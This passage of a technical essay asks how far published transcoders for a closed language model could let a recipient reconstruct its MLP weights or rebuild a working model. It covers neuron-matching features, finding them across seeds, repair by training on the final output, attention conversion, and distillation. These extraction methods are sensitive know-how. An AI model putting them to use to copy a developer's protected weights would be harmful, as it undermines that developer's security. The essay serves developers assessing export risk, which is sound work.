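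Errors of this size would make it pointless to rebuild the MLP directly from the copies. Even if the recipient knew every neuron's exact activation, copied writing directions that had a cosine of 0.7 with the originals and unrelated errors would give a reconstruction error of about 51%. A transcoder trained on the same layer had an error of 16.6%, so the recipient would do better to run the transcoder as it is. The copies might be more useful as starting values for training a new MLP.

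A second obstacle is that a neuron feature's encoder merges the gate and up vectors into one. Given only (1, 1), a recipient can't tell whether the original vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1) or both (0.5, 0.5). But many neurons have a copy for each sign, and a recipient can recover the original vectors from the two copies. If the copies are (1, 1) and (1, −1), half their sum is the gate vector, (1, 0), and half their difference is the up vector, (0, 1).

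A recipient might find such pairs without the original model, because the two copies write in opposite directions. If each decoder has a cosine of 0.7 with its true direction and the errors are unrelated, the two decoders have a cosine of about −0.49 with each other, far from what chance would produce. The recovered gate and up vectors would also have cosines of about 0.7 with the real ones, if the recipient got the relative lengths of the two encoders right. These figures assume idealised errors, and in a real dictionary, other features might have opposing decoders for unrelated reasons.

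In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, early layers would reveal less than later ones. Neuron features make up an average of 22% of active features in the first half of the 4B model's layers and 53% in the second half, compared with 12% and 43% in the 12B model. In Qwen 3 1.7B, the share instead falls from 26% to 14%. Mixture-of-experts models may also reveal less, since only about a quarter of the neurons had a match in the one layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

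There is little evidence on CLTs, which is a problem because the published transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku are CLTs. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Two-thirds of the way through each model, neuron features made up 28.7% and 13.0% of the layer's features, respectively, and 49% and 38% of the activations. In both CLTs, features that resembled a neuron wrote less to later layers. Features with no matching neuron typically had over 80% of their squared decoder length in later layers, while one group of features in late layers that closely matched neurons had about half there.

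A CLT may also have no counterpart for some neurons. In the toy model from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the CLT's second-layer features were never active. None of its working features therefore copied the neuron that combines the two XOR results, and a recipient would have learned the layer's outputs without learning its weights.

A copy's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the original weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained dense copies of the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The full-width copy contained a match for 72.6% of the original's neurons, while the copy with an eighth as many neurons matched only 0.9%. Sparse transcoders on a nearby layer are about as accurate as the smaller copy but match far more neurons. A developer concerned about revealing the weights therefore has to measure the match directly.

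### Finding the copies without the original

A recipient can't calculate which features are neuron features without the original MLP's neurons. In the 4B transcoder in the first table, fewer than one in ten features are copies of neurons, and the file doesn't mark which ones.

A recipient with two transcoders trained from different seeds could narrow the search by keeping only the features that appear in both. With the TopK transcoders of 256,000 features, this would leave 20,400 features, 62% of them neuron features. With the JumpReLU transcoders, it would leave 67,000, about one in five of them neuron features. In both cases, the recipient would discard most of the dictionary but keep most of the neuron features.

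In small networks, recurrence can identify neurons almost exactly. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained several oversized student networks to imitate a target network, then grouped the weight vectors that the students had in common. These matched the target's incoming weights, apart from sign or scale, and the method overestimated layer sizes by less than 10%. It works because a student can reach zero error only by representing every neuron of the target at least once. Transcoders lack this guarantee because they have a different design and their error is far from zero, as the 54,000 unexplained recurring features illustrate. Martinelli and colleagues didn't consider their method a practical threat because the networks it recovered were so small.

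A recipient may not need a deliberate second run, because public suites often include several transcoders for the same layer, with different widths or target L0 values, and neuron features may recur across those too. For TopK transcoders, publishing the random seed and training code would let the recipient regenerate the starting weights and see which encoders moved furthest from them. Activation frequencies would also help, because neuron features are active much more often than other features.

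A team could run the seed comparison inside the enclave and export one transcoder per layer. Researchers would still want to know which features recurred across seeds, because they have most reason to trust those. But a recipient could also use a list of those features to decide where to look for copies of the model's neurons.

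## How far further training can repair a replacement model

The transcoders in the earlier replacement tests had been trained to reproduce MLP outputs, and researchers put them into the model without training the combination further. A recipient could continue that training, so a developer has to consider how well an exported set could work after more training, as well as how well it works as received.

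### Matching each layer or matching the answer

Transcoder training usually penalises errors in each MLP's output. A researcher can instead run the whole replacement model and adjust the transcoders to lower the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the original model's.

Layer-by-layer training and training on the final output can favor different predictions. Suppose two MLPs add 4 and 6 to one entry of the residual stream, and only the total of 10 affects the answer. The first transcoder has too few active features to predict more than 3, while the second predicts 6 exactly. Layer-by-layer training can't improve on this, so the total stays at 9. Training on the final output would raise the second prediction to 7, which would restore the total and make the answer right. But the summed squared error would double from 1 to 2, and the second transcoder would no longer match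 its MLP's output.

Running the whole replacement model during training also lets later transcoders learn from the slightly wrong inputs that earlier ones produce. But training every layer at once can be harder because later layers have to adapt to early layers that are still changing rapidly, according to *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025). As a compromise, the paper's method for replacing a network's layers adds one replacement at a time by default and keeps training the replacements already added.

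In transcoder papers, "joint" training often means only that the loss sums the reconstruction errors of all layers, as in the CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues and the per-layer transcoders of Lange and colleagues. Neither loss includes the model's final probabilities. Per-layer transcoders share no weights, so if they all read the original model's activations, minimising the sum of their errors is the same as minimising each error separately.

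*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes another way to use the model's final output in training. It starts at the last layer, training sparse features to match the output probabilities, then works backwards, training each layer's features to predict those of the layer after it. These features describe the residual stream rather than MLP outputs, so they couldn't replace the MLPs directly.

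### A short fine-tune for sparse autoencoders

The best measurements of this kind of repair come from sparse autoencoders. Passing a model's activations through an autoencoder raises the model's next-token loss. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) tested how much of that increase a little training on the final output could remove. In the main comparison, Karvonen trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M in the usual way on 475 million tokens, then on another 25 million with a loss that gave equal weight to reconstruction error and KL divergence.

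The final stage removed 20–50% of the rise in loss caused by the autoencoder. If an autoencoder had raised a model's loss from 3.0 to 3.2, fine-tuning would lower it to between 3.10 and 3.16. For most settings, adding this short stage at the end worked at least as well as using the combined loss on all 500 million tokens, and training took about half the time. The exception was the sparsest autoencoder, with 20 active features, which was still improving when the short stage ended.

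Training on the final output takes about four times the usual compute per token, by Karvonen's estimate, because each step runs both the original and the modified model. Researchers also can't reuse one set of stored activations for many autoencoders. These drawbacks matter much less when the stage is only 25 million tokens long.

Much of the error was easy to correct. Karvonen got more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning even when he restricted the changes to the autoencoder's weight matrices to rank 2, so that each change had only two independent directions. A small correction placed after the autoencoder got about 60% of the benefit, but added little once he had fine-tuned the autoencoder. The repairs therefore seem to remove the same error, and at least half of the original rise in loss remains afterwards.

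More training on reconstruction may not achieve the same result as training on the final output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), autoencoders trained on the final output gave a lower loss than those trained on reconstruction alone, for the same number of active features. Doubling the training samples or enlarging the dictionary by two-thirds did not noticeably change this trade-off between loss and the number of active features.

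Further training doesn't always make the features more useful for research, though this wouldn't matter to a recipient who only wanted a capable model. Karvonen's fine-tuning improved some interpretability scores and lowered others, with larger changes for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones. Autoencoders trained on the combined loss throughout did notably worse on several of these tests, even though they preserved the model's predictions about as well. They may have learned different features that lead to similar predictions.

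Karvonen expected the method to improve replacement models built from transcoders, but he tested it on autoencoders. Repairing a full set of transcoders is a larger job because every replaced MLP adds errors.

### Training transcoders on the final output

Lindsey and colleagues report fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders on the final output. This lowered the replacement model's KL divergence but, to their surprise, did not improve the replacement score of the attribution graphs. The set became a better copy of the model without explaining more of its computation by that measure. A reviewer could reasonably ask why a team that only wants to draw graphs needs to export a fine-tuned set. Shabalin and Piotrowski used Karvonen's method of balancing the two losses to train the correction that made pruned neurons a better replacement than transcoders.

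Replacing even one layer can leave a lot of damage to repair. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports that replacing a single MLP in Pythia-160M with a transcoder raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on only 25% of the data. The figure is rough because loss on the test prompts did not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports the most encouraging result for repairing a whole model. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They combined the original model's MLPs with the reasoning model's attention and other weights, then added a small transcoder at each of the 28 layers to supply the difference between the two models' MLPs. They trained all the transcoders together on about 380 million tokens to match both the final probabilities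 and the internal activations.

The table shows how often each model's first choice of next token differed from the reasoning model's, on 5 million tokens of text the reasoning model wrote.

| Model | Different first choice |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% |
| Its MLPs, with the reasoning model's other weights | 28.5% |
| The same, plus transcoders averaging 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
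| The same, plus transcoders averaging 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| The same as the second row, with the MLPs themselves retrained | 8.5% |

The denser transcoders gave over 96% of the improvement from fully retraining the MLPs. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the repaired models typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. They also stayed coherent over answers of about 13,000 tokens, so small errors at each token don't necessarily ruin a long text.

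These transcoders had less to approximate than those in an exported set, because the older model's MLPs were still running and did most of the computation. The transcoders supplied only what reasoning training had changed, which took 0.1–10 active features per layer, compared with the 20–200 typical when a transcoder imitates a whole MLP. The result is strong evidence that joint training on the final output works across many layers, but weak evidence that it could repair a model in which every MLP is a sparse approximation.

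### Putting new attention around existing MLPs

A recipient would also have to replace the missing attention layers. Researchers have done something similar for years to make models run faster on long texts. They replace attention in an existing model with components such as Mamba or linear attention, which use less compute because they keep a running summary of the text so far instead of looking back at every earlier token.

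*Transformers to SSMs* (2024) introduced the MOHAWK conversion method and used it to turn the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 into a Mamba model. This took 3 billion tokens, under 1% of the 315 billion used to pretrain the open Mamba models. The converted model scored higher on common-sense and language benchmarks than earlier models of similar size without full attention.

MOHAWK's training depended on access to the original model, Phi. For the first 240 million tokens, the new components learned to imitate Phi's attention and the outputs of its blocks. For the remaining 2.76 billion tokens, the model learned to match Phi's final probabilities. According to *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), MOHAWK copies the original's MLPs, embeddings and normalisation parameters, but does not freeze them in this last stage. The results therefore don't show how well new attention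 can work with fixed MLPs.

*The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) initialized a Mamba model from a transformer's weights. Further training on instructions and preferences brought the converted model close to the original's accuracy in chat, with relatively little compute.

The costs have since fallen. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to linear attention using 350–700 million tokens. It reports that quality stayed close to the original models' and that converting the largest cost less than $2,000. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 72-billion-parameter model on 700 million tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is slightly less than the estimate for training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, although running the original model as a teacher adds to the conversion's total.

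In its full-replacement tests, *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) trained only the layers that replaced attention for 200 passes through the data, then trained the whole model, including the original MLPs, for another 100. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) does the reverse swap, keeping a model's attention and replacing its MLPs with randomly initialised sparse layers. It notes that replacing even one layer this way requires retraining the full model.

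### What a recipient would not have

The conversion projects started with nearly everything that a recipient of a transcoder set would lack, so the $2,000 figure does not imply that the recipient could turn the set into a working model at a similar price.

| Available when converting an open model | Available to a recipient of transcoders |
|---|---|
| The exact MLPs | Sparse approximations |
| Embeddings and normalisation parameters | Neither |
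| The original's attention patterns and internal activations on any text | Neither |
| The original's full next-token probabilities | Only what the developer's public service returns, often just text |

The missing embeddings are a particular problem because the transcoders were trained on vectors in the original model's coordinates. If a feature detects "France" by reading the direction (1, 0), it will stay inactive when a new embedding table represents "France" as (0, 1). Training can move the new embeddings towards the directions that the transcoders read, but the recipient has no original activations to use as training targets. The recipient could also train the transcoders, which would make the fit easier but might gradually erase what they learned from the original model.

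A closed model built from a public one is more worrying, because the recipient could already have embeddings and attention weights in nearly the right coordinates. The adapter experiments show that parts of such closely related models can work together, since combining the older MLPs with the reasoning model's other weights brought the combined model's predictions closer to the reasoning model's. But the combined model showed little sign of reasoning until the researchers added the transcoders, so much of what the extra training contributed must have depended on changes to the MLPs.

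For a developer, this means a small set of transcoders describing only how the closed model differs from a public one could reveal more of what makes the closed model valuable than a much larger set of ordinary transcoders. The adapter experiments don't show how much such a set would reveal to a recipient, because they always used the reasoning model's own attention, which a recipient would not have.

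### Distillation without any internal files

Someone who wants a closed model's abilities can also use distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's outputs. Distillation that uses only text requires only access to the public service. A transcoder set gives a recipient extra capability only if it adds something to this method.

DeepSeek made the reasoning model in the adapter experiments by distillation, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 samples from its larger model, R1. The smaller model learned to write long chains of reasoning, and its benchmark accuracy rose. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also cites work in which as few as 1,000 reasoning examples brought out reasoning in a model that had not previously shown it.

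Earlier research found that base models already show some of the self-checking typical of reasoning models, so the training examples may partly bring out existing abilities. These results therefore don't mean that a few thousand answers can copy a frontier model. The larger training run probably added knowledge too. In an automated classification of the adapter features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, while only 8.6% related directly to reasoning. The researchers treat these shares as a rough measure.

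A transcoder set might add knowledge that distillation would miss. Text from a public service covers only the questions that someone asked and the model answered. A transcoder can also have features for subjects the model would refuse to discuss, if those subjects appeared in the transcoder's training text. The developer can also limit or block suspicious use of a service, but can't recall a transcoder file once others have a copy.

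Someone distilling a model can start from a complete public model whose attention, embeddings and MLPs already work together. With transcoders, they would have to build or adapt the missing parts before the features are useful, using compute that could have gone into more distillation. The transcoders might therefore slow them down.

None of the training experiments described above measures which effect is larger. Karvonen and the adapter researchers had the original models to train against, and the attention-conversion projects had exact MLPs.

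### A comparison with and without the set

Researchers could test this on an open model by treating it as closed. Gemma 3 27B would suit the purpose because Google has already published per-layer transcoders for it. Several teams would receive the same smaller public model, the same text written by Gemma 3 27B, and the same training budget, and would differ only in the additional files they were given.

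| Additional files | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Measures what distillation achieves by itself |
| The full transcoder set | Shows what the set adds |
| Sparse layers of the same size with random weights | Checks whether any gain comes merely from having a larger network |
| The original MLP weights | Shows what a leak of the exact MLPs would add |

The smaller model should come from another developer, so that a shared tokenizer or similar training data doesn't make the transcoders unusually easy to fit. It should also be clearly weaker than Gemma 3 27B, or there would be little to gain. A second round could use a public model and a fine-tuned version of it, to test the case where the recipient already has most of the right coordinates.

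Researchers should measure the budget in arithmetic operations rather than tokens, because each token takes more computation to process with a wide transcoder set. They would need to try several budgets, since a set might help only those with little compute. Each team should also be free to choose how it uses its files, because a valuable set could look harmless if everyone had to follow one poor method.

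All teams would then test their models on the same benchmarks, including long tasks and questions about obscure facts that the larger model answers correctly and the smaller one doesn't. The most useful result would be how much compute the transcoders save compared with distillation alone. For example, distillation alone might need three times as much compute to reach the same score.

A developer could use this figure to set an export policy. If the transcoders helped no more than the random layers, the developer would have little reason to withhold them over concerns about general capability. That result would be convincing only if the teams had made a serious effort. If the transcoders helped nearly as much as the original MLPs, the developer should protect them as it protects the model's weights.
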